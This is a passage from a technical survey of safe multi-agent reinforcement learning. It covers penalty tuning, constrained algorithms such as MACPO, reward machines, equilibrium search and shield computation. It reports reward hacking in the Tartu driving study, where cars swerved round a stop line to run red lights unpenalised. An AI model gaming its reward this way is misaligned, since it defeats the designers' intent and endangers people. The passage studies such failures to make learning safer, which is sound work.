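*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) provides a better test of tuning. Ten simulated cars drive in a line. The front car speeds up and slows down at random, and nine learning agents drive the others. Once a second, each agent chooses to brake, hold its speed or accelerate, knowing only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. The agents' task is to minimise the sum of these distances over a 100-second episode while keeping each distance above 0 and below 200 metres.

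The researchers trained the penalised team with MAPPO, a leading MARL algorithm, and added a penalty for every step spent in an unsafe state. They started at 100 and kept doubling the penalty until the cars became less safe again, which led them to 1,600. In the comparison team, they gave each car its own shield and trained the cars one after another, a method they call cascading learning.

| Method | Lowest cost |
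|---|---|
| Random driving | 71,871 (average) |
| Cascading learning with shields | 26,435 |
| MAPPO with a penalty of 1,600 | 16,854 |

Averaged over nine distances and 100 seconds, these costs correspond to a gap of about 29 metres for the shielded cars and 19 metres for the best penalised ones. Brorholt and colleagues inspected the lowest-cost policy and found that its cars drove very close together and risked crashing.

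The penalty made closer driving a reasonable choice. Cars that crash come to a standstill and stay in the unsafe state, so a crash halfway through an episode lowers the total reward by about 50 × 1,600 = 80,000. Driving at a distance of 19 metres instead of 29 raises it by about 9,600. Closer driving therefore gives a higher average reward unless it causes a crash in more than about one episode in eight.

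Brorholt and colleagues also tried higher penalties, but the cars became less safe when the penalty rose beyond 1,600. A higher penalty can only make crashing less attractive to an agent that optimises perfectly, so this is a failure of learning. The researchers don't explain it, but one plausible cause is the noise in the returns that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described.

MAPPO's results also varied widely between runs, whereas cascading learning produced very similar policies in every run. Many MAPPO policies still had a cost above 100,000 at the end of training, worse than driving at random, and most of that cost came from the penalty. To measure safety directly, Brorholt and colleagues charted the share of safe episodes out of 1,000, averaged over ten runs. The share tended to rise with training, but "a significant amount of violations remain". They observed no violations by the shielded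 cars.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shield, because the two teams also used different learning algorithms, and MAPPO ran with its default settings. When Brorholt and colleagues trained a single shielded policy to control all nine cars, it did barely better than random driving. The shield made the cars safe, but the low cost seems to have come from training them one at a time.

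In the second test, the penalised team had no advantage. Ten agents ran the units of a simulated chemical plant and had to buy raw material cheaply without letting a tank overflow or run dry. The same doubling procedure gave a penalty of 25,600 per unsafe step. The best penalised policy cost 291 per episode, compared with 172 for cascading learning with shields. The penalty was almost 90 times the cost of a whole episode under the best penalised policy, so one bad episode could distort an average over a thousand.

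### A factory with several requirements

Real specifications usually contain more than one requirement. Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, turned a list of them into reward terms for a simulated factory with 25 machines. Each agent carries an item from machine to machine and then to the exit. It earns 1 for each finished task and loses 0.1 for each step. The researchers trained independent learners for 5,000 episodes of at most 50 steps, ten times for each reward:

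| Requirement | Penalty | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the machines the item needs | 0.2 | The agents learned it easily, but took longer to finish; higher penalties slowed them further |
| Stay on the paths | 0.1 | The agents learned it easily and finished just as fast |
| Do not bump into other agents | 0.4 | The agents needed a larger penalty to learn it; a big one slowed learning |
| Freeze during an emergency signal | 1.0 | The agents obeyed, but did not finish their work in time |

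The first three results come from teams of four, and the last from a team of six. Using all the penalties together reduced violations with both four and eight agents. It did not slow the team of four, but the team of eight took longer under all three learning algorithms that Ritz and colleagues tried.

The first three requirements were fairly easy because an agent gained nothing by breaking them. An item put in the wrong machine comes out unchanged, and an agent that tries to enter a full cell stays where it is. Obeying the emergency signal, however, conflicted with the task, because an agent that ignored it could finish sooner. When the penalty for ignoring the signal applied from the start, the agents learned always to obey it, but they failed to complete their items within 50 steps.

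Introducing the penalties gradually worked better than applying them all from the start. In the emergency test, the agents learned the basic task first, and the remaining penalties took effect around episode 2,500. The agents then obeyed the signal and still finished the task. Ritz and colleagues suggest that some penalties discourage exploration if they come too early, the same reason Knox and colleagues gave for starting a driver on a low penalty. With eight agents, the gradual schedule brought the independent learners close to the speed of a team without safety terms, but it disrupted an algorithm called VDN, which ended up only slightly faster than with all the penalties from the start.

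The emergency result is also hard to interpret. Ritz and colleagues put every reward and penalty into a potential and, for this test, set the potential to zero at the end of the episode with a γ of 1. Taken literally, their description implies that all the terms cancel, so every policy has the same return and the agents have nothing to optimise. The agents clearly learned something, so the description may not match the program exactly.

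Still, the factory provides an argument for using rewards even alongside shields. If several agents want to leave by the same exit, blocking unsafe moves prevents collisions but may leave them all waiting forever. Ritz and colleagues point out that the agents also need a reason to learn to take turns.

### Three million kilometres between incidents

The strongest evidence for reward design comes from driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple in a simulator called Gigaflow. They used self-play, in which every simulated road user runs a copy of the policy being trained. Up to 150 agents share a map, including cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.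 It costs less than $8,000 at the quoted price of under $5 per million kilometres.

The agents learned without human driving data or a shield. The main terms of the reward were:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | 1 |
| Collision | −(C + 0.1 × speed in metres per second), with C between 0 and 3 |
| Leaving the road | between −3 and 0 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | between −1 and 0 |

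Smaller terms discourage harsh braking and reversing, and encourage the agent to keep to its lane and keep moving.

The simulator draws new penalty values for every agent in every episode, and each agent observes only its own. A single policy therefore learns a range of driving styles, from reckless to very careful, and the designer can pick one after training. Every agent also gets practice with reckless drivers. To make the traffic harder, the simulator occasionally stops up to 5% of the agents from seeing other vehicles, and makes up to 10% brake for no reason.

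For the long test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave all the drivers the highest penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents (any collision or departure from the road). For comparison, they cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States.

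Under these settings, the penalty for a collision at 20 metres per second is 5, equal to the reward for five waypoints. The agent still has little to gain by taking a risk. If it has one waypoint left, waiting ten seconds for a gap reduces its return by about 0.06, partly through discounting and partly through a lost bonus for moving. It should therefore refuse any shortcut that adds more than about a 1% chance of a crash. The measured crash rate is far lower than one might expect from this threshold, presumably because a skilled driver rarely has to choose between a crash risk and a delay.

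Getting agents to stop at red lights required more than a penalty. With the training discount, a two-minute wait reduces the value of all later rewards by about a third, so an agent might prefer to take the penalty and drive on. The designers solved this by changing the training environment so that red lights lasted at most ten seconds. The policy then also waited at the longer lights it occasionally encountered in other simulators.

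### What the low rate is evidence for

Suppose the specification is P≤0.01 [F incident] for a ten-kilometre trip, meaning that the probability of an incident must be at most 1%. At one incident per 3 million kilometres, the estimated probability is about 0.0003%, so the policy almost certainly meets the specification under the test conditions. It fails a specification that forbids incidents altogether, because some occurred. At this rate, a fleet of 100,000 cars each driving 30 kilometres a day would have about one incident a day.

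To be 95% confident that incidents happen less than once per 3 million kilometres, a tester has to observe about 9 million kilometres without one. Gigaflow can simulate that distance quickly and cheaply, but a fleet of 100 real cars, each driving 200 kilometres a day, would need 450 days to cover it.

So the evidence has to come mostly from simulation, and the conditions of this test were favorable. The cars all ran the same cautious policy, on maps they had trained on, with accurate positions for the vehicles around them. The testers removed the random disturbances to steering and acceleration and let the cars make decisions more than four times as often as in training. They also made each car perceive vehicles as slightly larger than they were, which adds a safety margin.

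The same policy had more trouble among other drivers. In 44,097 short scenes based on recorded traffic, it had 187 collisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all of them and judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the rest, another vehicle swerved into the car or the scene began with a collision. The scenes last eight seconds each, about 98 hours in total, so the policy caused one avoidable collision about every 20 hours, compared with one incident every 17.5 years in self-play. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the scenes include many difficult manoeuvres, but they differ by a factor of nearly 8,000, which suggests that the self-play result depended heavily on everyone driving alike.

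When incidents are this rare, errors in the simulator matter as well. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that rare programming mistakes caused a large share of the remaining incidents, and that many cars "left the road" through gaps in the map less than a millimetre wide. They repeatedly watched recordings, fixed the errors and trained again. They state that they worked only in simulation and largely left out the problem of perceiving the road through sensors.

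Model checking would not remove these gaps between simulator and road, but it would catch failures that don't show up in a measured average, such as a policy that performs very well overall but crashes every time at one unusual junction.

### Attempts to repeat and improve the result

A smaller team used a similar method but could not match these results. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained models on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually want to deploy a real car. The models were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on at most 630 years of driving. They scored about 30 out of 100 on one standard set of test routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's policy. The team concludes that its collision rates are still too high for real traffic.

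Some failures came from what the penalty measured. In the Tartu simulator, a car loses reward if it crosses a stop line while the light is red, but the line covers only the lane that enters the junction. Some cars learned to swing into the oncoming lane, drive round the end of the line and run the light without losing reward. This is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. It accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected. Most of the others arose because the test used a stricter definition of running a light than the training did. Raising the penalty would not have closed the loophole, but penalizing cars for entering the junction on red might have.

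Sisask and colleagues also varied the size of the penalty between 0 and 1 and measured how behaviour changed. Cars with a very low penalty for leaving the road did so more often, but above 0.25 a higher penalty made no further difference. Collisions between two cars depended on both cars' penalties. At least one car had a penalty below 0.1 in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a car. When one car's penalty was that low, the other's made little difference, so raising the penalty for one agent in a team doesn't protect it from the rest.

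A penalty also doesn't teach an agent the local customs. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used a reward of 1 for arriving and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Among recorded human traffic, the resulting policy caused a collision in 2.1% of the test scenes. When they also trained it to stay close to a model of human driving, based on only 30 minutes of recordings, the collision rate fell to 0.7%, but departures from the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. As in the doorway problem, self-play may settle on a convention that works perfectly among copies but fails with people. Cornelisse and colleagues criticise Gigaflow for needing nine individually tuned reward terms, though its designers call the reward "minimalistic" and drew most of the weights at random from ranges.

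It is also unclear how much of Gigaflow's success comes from training many agents together. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training a single car among recorded and rule-based traffic, and found no consistent advantage for self-play. Other recent work mainly offers encouraging examples. *TerraZero* (2026), for instance, presents drives in which a self-play policy yields to a jaywalking pedestrian and handles a construction zone. These drives show that the policy can handle such situations, but not how often it fails.

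PlusAI (2026), which uses self-play and develops software for self-driving trucks, writes that "True safety demands guarantees, checks, and verification". Its learned policy proposes several paths, and a separate safety layer checks them for collisions before the truck follows one.

### Signs that a penalty is failing

Designers can easily recognise a stalled team if they record finished tasks as well as collisions. The robots that stalled on the MIT map and the factory agents that ran out of time would look successful in a chart that showed only violations. If completed tasks fall along with collisions, the lower collision count means little, and it makes sense to reduce the penalty or introduce it later, and to check whether the agents have any way to agree on who goes first.

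Accepted risk is harder to see because a short test may contain no crash. The distances between agents reveal it much sooner. If the average gap keeps shrinking while the return rises, as one would expect of a policy like the best one in the platoon, the agents are probably trading safety for reward.

The designer has to train the team several times to see differences between runs. If three runs in ten end in an unsafe policy, someone who trains once has a 70% chance of missing the problem. Choosing the run with the lowest cost doesn't solve this, and in the platoon it would have selected cars that drove dangerously close. The designer needs to measure safety separately in every run, and the worst run is better evidence about the method than the best one. If safety gets worse as the penalty goes up, as it did in the platoon beyond 1,600, a still larger penalty is unlikely to help, and the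 designer should change the algorithm or add a shield.

Safety should also be measured independently of the penalty. The cars that drove round the stop line were not penalised for it in training, so the problem did not show up in the reward. Sisask and colleagues found the loophole because the test routes came with their own definition of running a red light.

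## Learning with explicit limits or with rewards generated from a formula

A designer who measures violations separately from the reward can also give the learning algorithm a limit on them. In constrained learning, the algorithm maximises return while keeping the expected cost, a second score that counts unsafe events, within a budget. The designer sets the budget, and the algorithm calculates how heavily to penalise unsafe events.

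The most common way to do this is the Lagrangian method. Let J_R be the expected return, J_C the expected total cost and d the budget. The algorithm trains the team to maximise

J_R − λ(J_C − d)

where λ, the multiplier, acts as the penalty. After each round of training, the algorithm updates it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the team is over budget and falls while the team is under budget. If η = 0, the multiplier stays constant and acts as an ordinary fixed penalty, as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position*, which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning.

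### Why one fixed penalty can fail

Suppose a team can choose between two policies. Policy A has an expected return of 10 and causes an accident in 30% of episodes. Policy B has an expected return of 4 and never causes an accident. If the designer allows accidents in at most 10% of episodes, the team gets the highest average return by using A in a third of episodes and B in the rest. This gives an accident rate of 10% and an average return of 6.

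No fixed penalty leads a learner to this mix. With a penalty of C per accident, A scores 10 − 0.3C and B scores 4. If C is below 20, A scores higher, and the team runs three times the permitted risk. If C is above 20, B scores higher, and the team gets 2 points less return than the limit allows. At exactly 20, both policies and every mix of them score 4, so the score doesn't favor the right mix.

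A multiplier λ eventually does better, at least on average. Suppose it starts at 0 with η = 1. The team uses A, which exceeds the limit by 0.2, so λ rises by 0.2 per round and passes 20 after about a hundred rounds. The team then switches to B, which is 0.1 under the limit, so λ falls by 0.1 per round until the team prefers A again. From then on, λ stays near 20 and the team uses B twice as often as A, which on average is exactly the best mix.

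But in each round the team follows either A, which breaks the limit, or B, never the mix, so the final policy is also one or the other when training stops. *TRIDENT* (2026) raises the same objection to Lagrangian methods in general, that the multipliers oscillate while the agents routinely take unsafe actions. It replaces the multiplier with a requirement that each update move the policy closer to the safe set.

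To deploy the mix, the designer has to save both policies and draw one at random at the start of each episode. All the robots need the same draw. If two robots draw separately, they both use A in one episode out of nine and both use B in four. In the other four they follow different policies, and nobody has measured the risk of that combination.

Whether a fixed penalty fails also depends on the limit. If the designer allowed no accidents, any penalty above 20 would correctly select B. When there are finitely many policies and at least one is perfectly safe, any penalty larger than the largest possible gain in return divided by the smallest non-zero risk will select a perfectly safe policy. So a penalty can express "never collide", but there may be no penalty that expresses "collide with probability at most 0.1".

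Ramirez and colleagues give an even starker example, in which the task is to minimise cos(x), for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) below some limit between 0 and 1. A fixed penalty c turns this into minimising cos(x) + c·sin(x), whose minimum is always at one end of the range. For c below 1 it is at π/2, which breaks the limit, and for c above 1 it is at 0, which is needlessly cautious. The right answer lies between the two ends, and no value of c makes it a minimum, even a tied one. The plain multiplier update doesn't converge on this problem either. It needs damping, for example by making the multiplier respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated total.

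Ramirez and colleagues also compared the two approaches on a small classification task with a 70% target for one of the outputs. They tried the same 20 values, spread over six orders of magnitude, first as penalties and then as step sizes for the multiplier. None of the penalties came within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of the step sizes did. The multiplier reached 84% accuracy at the target, and the penalty that came closest to the target reached 74%. They concede that a finer search might have found a penalty that works. The task involved no reinforcement learning and no second agent, so the result is evidence about tuning effort more than about safety.

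Their other argument, which matters more to someone judging a team that others have trained, is that a relaxed limit is easier to notice than a lowered penalty. If a developer relaxes a limit from 1% to 2%, anyone who reads the specification can see it. Lowering a penalty from 1,000 to 800 may relax the requirement just as much, but it looks like ordinary tuning.

### Constrained algorithms for teams

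*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) extends constrained learning to teams whose agents share a reward but each have their own costs and cost limits. In its main algorithm, MACPO, the agents update one at a time in random order. Each agent looks for a better policy close to its current one, given the updates that others have already made. A change by one agent can raise another's costs, so every update leaves later agents less room to change their policies.

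Gu and colleagues prove that every joint policy in the resulting sequence stays within all budgets and earns at least as much reward as the one before. A fixed penalty gives no comparable guarantee throughout training. However, the guarantee limits only the expected cost, requires the team's first policy to be within budget, and assumes an idealised algorithm that knows the exact value of every action in every state.

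The version that trains neural networks estimates those values from samples and replaces the constraint with a linear approximation. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that it can produce a policy that exceeds the cost limit. When this happens, the agent makes an update that only reduces cost. Their second algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, uses Lagrange multipliers and is easier to run, but according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it does not guarantee that hard constraints are met.

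In the original experiments, several agents each controlled some of the joints of a simulated robot, such as a four-legged "ant", and had to keep it from crashing into marked areas. Teams trained with either algorithm started with unsafe policies, but their safety costs fell to zero or nearly zero in all tasks, over five runs each. Three algorithms without constraints kept violating the limits. One of these, HAPPO, earned at least as much reward as the constrained teams on every task, so the limits did reduce reward.

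A test from October 2026 went much worse. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, had three agents push a package past an obstacle to a goal. The package must never touch the obstacle, which is a limit on the team as a whole. They trained each method six times and tested every trained team in 500 episodes. With one obstacle, the results were:

| Method | Reached the goal | Never touched the obstacle | Both |
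|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no constraint | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

The team trained with MACPO, the algorithm backed by a theorem, touched the obstacle slightly more often than an unconstrained team. The team trained with MAPPO-Lagrangian was safer than the unconstrained team but completed fewer episodes safely.

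Zheng and colleagues attribute the problem to giving every agent the same shared cost. When the package drifts towards the obstacle, one robot may need to push sideways while the other two keep going. If all three receive the same penalty, all three change course, and the team can get stuck. SafeDiSTL therefore splits each increase in cost among the robots in proportion to how strongly each one's action affected the package's clearance. If the cost rises by 0.3 and the robots' shares of the influence are 60%, 20% and 20%, their individual costs rise by 0.54, 0.18 and 0.18, which still average 0.3. It continues to update the multiplier using the undivided team cost.

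The method needs a differentiable simulator and measures only the size of a robot's influence, so a robot that pushes hard to steer the package clear can receive a large share of the blame. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL's teams avoided contact in only 17.4% of episodes, compared with 21.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

These figures come from the designers of a rival method. Their version of MAPPO-Lagrangian resets its multipliers whenever an agent starts an update, so the penalty can't build up over training as it does in the two-policy example. Constraints also worked in one of their other tests, where six agents controlled the traffic entering a city centre. MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and SafeDiSTL all nearly eliminated overcrowding and differed mainly in how much traffic they let through. MACPO let through 48% as much as the unconstrained team, MAPPO-Lagrangian 42% and SafeDiSTL 71%. A designer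 can't assume from an algorithm's name that a team will meet its limit.

Each agent can also have its own multiplier. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent raises its multiplier after an episode in which its own safety score fell below the threshold. The justification is strong duality, which means that the problem with multipliers has the same best value as the problem with limits, and which holds under one of the paper's assumptions. Strong duality also holds in the two-policy example, since both values are 6. But at the correct multiplier of 20, policy A is still one of the best policies, with a risk of 0.3, so the designer still has to find a policy that respects the limit.

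### A reward equal to the probability of failure

A designer can generate the cost from a formula instead of choosing it by hand. A program turns the formula into an automaton that tracks whether the requirement still holds. For G ¬collision, this is the same two-state monitor as for Pac-Man's ghost. The program then assigns a reward of −1 to the step from "fine so far" to "violated" and 0 to every other step.

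A run can take that step only once. Without discounting, its return is therefore −1 if a collision ever occurs and 0 if none does. The expected return is the average of these values:

J_R = −1 × P(collision) + 0 × P(no collision) = −P(collision)

A policy that maximises this return minimises the probability of a collision. If some joint policy never collides, every optimal joint policy also avoids collisions entirely. Riley's claim that a numerical reward cannot capture complex safety demands is therefore too strong, at least for requirements that a finite monitor can check.

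*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Alternating-Time Logic* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2024) says that such a translation should be faithful, meaning that maximising the reward maximises the probability of meeting the requirement, and effective, meaning that learning quickly converges to an optimal policy. The −1 reward is faithful, but it can be very ineffective when accidents are rare, for the reason Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave.

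Discounting also breaks the equality. With γ = 0.99, a policy that collides in the first step with probability 0.1, and otherwise never, has a return of −0.1. A policy that always collides at step 300 has a return of about −0.05, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05, so training favors the policy that always collides. That policy would also satisfy a limit of 0.1 on discounted cost, the kind of limit that Gu and colleagues use. SafeDiSTL avoids this problem by adding up costs without discounting.

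If the reward covers only safety, a team that never moves earns the maximum of 0, just as it satisfies the formula the reward came from. The designer could add a reward for the task, but would then have to choose the weight of the −1 for a violation, as with any hand-designed penalty. It works better to reward only the task and use the automaton to assign a separate cost of 1 at the first violation. The expected cost is then the probability of a violation, so the budget d = 0.01 expresses P≤0.01 [F collision]. This states the requirement correctly, but whether the team satisfies it still depends on how well the algorithm learns.

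### Reward machines from a team's specification

A reward machine extends this idea to tasks with several stages. It is a finite-state machine that reads events and outputs rewards. Its state records how far the task has progressed, so the same event can earn a reward at one stage and nothing at another. Designers have mostly written reward machines for teams by hand. *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) generates them by model checking.

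Varricchione and colleagues write the team's task in a fragment of alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a language for what a group of agents can bring about. They need only formulas about what the whole team can achieve together. Hahn and colleagues illustrate ATL with two robots that push a carriage round a circular track with three positions, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise. If both push or both wait, the carriage stays put. Robot 0 cannot guarantee that the carriage reaches position 1, because robot 1 can copy each of its choices. But it can keep a carriage that starts at position 0 from ever reaching position 1, by waiting at position 0 and pushing at position 2.

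One of their tests shows how the method works. Three robots move on a ten-by-ten grid with coloured walls, and robot 1 has to reach a goal. Pressing a button lowers the wall of the same colour:

1. The user writes an abstract model with five states, from "no button pressed" to "goal reached", and a formula stating that the team can reach the goal.
2. A model checker called MCMAS finds a joint plan. Robot 1 presses yellow, robot 2 presses green, robots 2 and 3 press red together, and robot 1 walks to the goal.
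3. A program turns the plan into a reward machine for the team, and then into one machine per robot that contains only the events this robot can observe.
4. Each robot trains separately with its own machine and learns the actual movements, which the abstract model leaves out.

Because no teammate is learning in the same environment, the training avoids non-stationarity. The plan has already settled who does what.

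Varricchione and colleagues prove that, without discounting, the robots' individual returns bound the team's failure probability. For a requirement of the form G φ, the team's failure probability is at least the largest individual one and at most their sum. If three robots each fail with probability 0.02, the team fails with probability between 0.02 and 0.06. For a task with a goal, if three robots each succeed with probability 0.9, the team succeeds with probability between 0.7 and 0.9. These bounds don't ensure that each robot's own failure probability is low.

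The method also assumes that the abstract model is what Varricchione and colleagues call a safe abstraction, meaning that for every step in the abstract model, the real team has some policy that carries it out. This sense of "safe" is unrelated to accidents. The user has to supply such a model, and a useful one may not exist. If the model contains a step that the robots can't perform, the model checker may select a plan that they can't learn to carry out.

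The generated machines worked about as well as hand-written ones in a task with three robots and buttons, and in one where ten robots had to meet before going to their own goals. With 25 robots, training still succeeded, but MCMAS took 23 hours to find the plan. In a continuous world where two pursuers had to catch three moving targets in a set order, teams with generated machines learned the task. A team trained centrally on the same rewards without a machine never completed it.

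These results show that generated rewards help with learning, but the experiments mostly did not test safety. All the tasks had a goal, so none used the −1 reward, and the team experiments measured the number of steps to completion. The only task with something to avoid had a single agent, a robot that fetches coffee and post without breaking the decorations. The training also used discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, but the theorem about probabilities assumes no discounting.

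### Searching for an equilibrium

The agents so far have shared a specification, but cars from different owners each have their own, and a joint policy is of little use if one car can do better by ignoring it. In *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare*, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2022) look for joint policies that are approximately Nash equilibria. Each agent's score is the probability that it meets its own specification. A joint policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its score by more than ε by changing only its own policy.

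The main example has four cars at a junction. The black car has to cross before the green and orange cars, but they each have to cross before the black one. The blue car has to cross before the black one and stay a car's length ahead of green and orange. None of them may crash. The four cars can't all succeed, so the algorithm has to determine which combinations are possible and stable.

The algorithm first builds candidate policies from the cars' specifications, each of which breaks down into a graph of subgoals, such as "blue has crossed and black has not". For every subset of cars, it combines their graphs and trains a joint policy for each step from one subgoal to the next, as if the cars were cooperating. It then joins these short policies into complete ones and ranks them by the average score of all the cars.

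The algorithm then checks the candidates from best to worst. For each car, it sets up a game in which that car deviates to raise its score and all the others work together to lower it. If no car can gain more than ε against the others, the algorithm returns the joint policy, with instructions for how the others should punish a car that deviates. In the example, it rejects a candidate in which every car except the black one succeeds, because the black car can slip into the gap behind the blue one. It returns an equilibrium in which the black and blue cars succeed.

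The algorithm doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it estimates them by trying every action many times in every state it has reached. These estimates can be wrong if the samples are unlucky, which is why the guarantee holds only "with high probability". The user chooses a small number δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ, any joint policy the algorithm returns is an ε-Nash equilibrium. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, there is at most a 1% chance that the algorithm returns a joint policy in which some car could gain more than five percentage points by changing only its own policy.

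The theorem does not guarantee safety. A joint policy can be a perfect equilibrium even if some agents violate their specifications, including the requirement not to crash. Punishments could also cause crashes, because the other cars aim only to lower the deviating car's score, and running into it would do that. If a faulty brake made a car appear to deviate, the other cars might punish it and make the situation worse. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will find an equilibrium, or that the one it finds has the highest average score. In one variant, three cars could have succeeded if the blue one had waited in the middle of the junction for the others to catch up, but that policy was not among the candidates.

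The guarantee also requires a finite number of states, episodes of fixed length, and a simulator that can restart from any state seen before. In tests with three to five cars, the algorithm finished within 24 hours in all ten runs for each of five specifications, using about 2 to 62 million simulated steps. On average, no car could gain more than about 0.01 by deviating. A standard method that computes equilibria from an estimated model found equally stable equilibria, but they sometimes scored far lower, with an average of 0.05 instead of 0.58 in the test with five cars.

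Unlike penalties or multipliers, this approach returns one complete joint policy for the doorway problem, such as "blue goes first", so the two robots can't end up following different equilibria.

### What experience cannot settle

Some LTL requirements are hard to turn into a reward. For example, G F clean requires a robot to return to a clean state infinitely often. No finite run can show whether the robot satisfies this, so there is no definite event to reward. Rewarding each visit can favour the wrong behaviour. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a robot that visits the clean state in each of the first three steps and then never returns earns far more than one that returns every hundred steps for ever, although only the second satisfies the formula. The ATL fragment that Varricchione and colleagues use can't express such requirements. Other researchers have translated them into rewards,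 but the discount factor then has to be close enough to 1, and how close depends on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know.

Hahn and colleagues note that when agents see only part of the situation but can remember everything they have observed, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a group of them can enforce an ATL formula, even if the model is known. The question becomes decidable if the agents have finite memory. MCMAS avoids the problem by considering only plans in which an agent's action depends on what it currently observes.

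A robot may be unable to learn from experience which behavior satisfies even G ¬collision, the simplest safety requirement. Suppose a robot crosses a warehouse forever by one of two routes. One route never leads to a collision, the other does so with probability one in a billion per crossing, and the robot isn't told which is which. If it settles on the wrong route, it will eventually collide with probability 1. But after a million crossings on each route, there is a 99.9% chance that it has had no collision, and in that case its experience gives it no way to tell which route is safe.

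More practice doesn't remove the problem, because for any number of crossings fixed in advance, some collision rates are too low to show up. No learning algorithm is therefore guaranteed to find a policy that is probably close to the best for G ¬collision after a fixed amount of experience in an unknown environment. The same is true of F delivered, where one route might succeed once in a billion attempts and the other never.

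A time limit makes the guarantee possible again. If the requirement covers only the next thousand crossings, choosing the wrong route adds a risk of one in a million, and the robot can tolerate the mistake. This is one reason Jothimurugan and colleagues need fixed-length episodes. Knowing that every possible event has at least some minimum probability, such as one in a thousand, also helps, because the robot can then calculate how long it has to watch. And if a model shows which moves can lead to a collision at all, the robot doesn't have to estimate how often they do.

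## Computing a shield that blocks unsafe joint actions

To compute a shield, a designer needs only that kind of model, which records where each move can lead but not how likely each outcome is. A shield has to act before anything has gone wrong. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which brought shields into reinforcement learning, gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. A monitor for "never go over the cliff" detects no violation until the car is in the air. The shield has to make the car brake well before that, so someone has to work out in advance how early it must brake.

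### From a formula to a game

The designer starts with an abstraction of the environment, which lists a finite set of states and, for each state and joint action, the states that could come next. The abstraction has to include everything the real environment can do that matters for safety. It may also include things that never happen, which only make the shield more cautious.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out and, while the inflow valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in. The abstraction consists of the water levels and these ranges. It leaves out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, because that doesn't affect safety.

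The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in its new position for at least three seconds after each switch, to limit wear. A program translates the formula for these requirements into a specification automaton, the same kind of monitor as the one for Pac-Man's ghost. This one needs more states because it has to track how recently the valve switched.

The program then combines the two, so that each state of the product is a pair such as "94 litres, valve closed for three seconds". The product is a two-player safety game in which one player picks the actions and the other, the environment, picks any outcome that the abstraction allows. The first player wins if the game never reaches a state that violates the specification. Treating the environment as an opponent covers the worst case without any probabilities, even though the environment isn't actually hostile. In a team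 with a central shield, the agents together count as one player, because the shield monitors and can correct every action.

The game for the tank has 602 states, and Alshiekh and colleagues computed a shield from it in less than a second. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres could flow in while nothing flows out.

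### The winning region

Solving the game means finding the winning region, the set of states from which the agents can stay safe for ever, whatever the environment does. Goodall and colleagues give a short procedure for this:

1. Start with the set W of all states that do not yet violate the specification.
2. Remove every state from which no action surely stays in W. An action surely stays in W if all of its possible outcomes are in W.
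3. Repeat step 2 until a pass removes nothing.

The procedure always stops, because there are finitely many states to remove. The final set is called a fixed point, since another pass would leave it unchanged. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) states that a version that works backwards from the unsafe states takes time proportional to the size of the game.

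Suppose a robot is driving towards an obstacle d cells away, at a speed of 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step it chooses a new speed v′ that differs from its current speed by at most 1, then moves v′ cells forward, so its distance becomes d − v′. This distance must stay at 1 or more. With distances from 1 to 10, there are 40 states to begin with.

| Pass | Removed (distance, speed) | Reason |
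|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3) | The robot hits the obstacle even if it brakes |
| 2 | (3, 3) | Braking leads to (1, 2), which is no longer in W |
| 3 | None | Every remaining state has an action that stays in W |

The other 36 states form the winning region, which matches a direct calculation of braking distances. A robot that brakes as hard as it can from speed 3 still moves 2 cells and then 1, so it needs a distance of at least 4. From speed 2 it still moves 1 cell, so it needs a distance of at least 2.

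The shield follows directly from the winning region, because it allows an action only if the action surely leads to a state in W. For a robot at speed 3, this gives:

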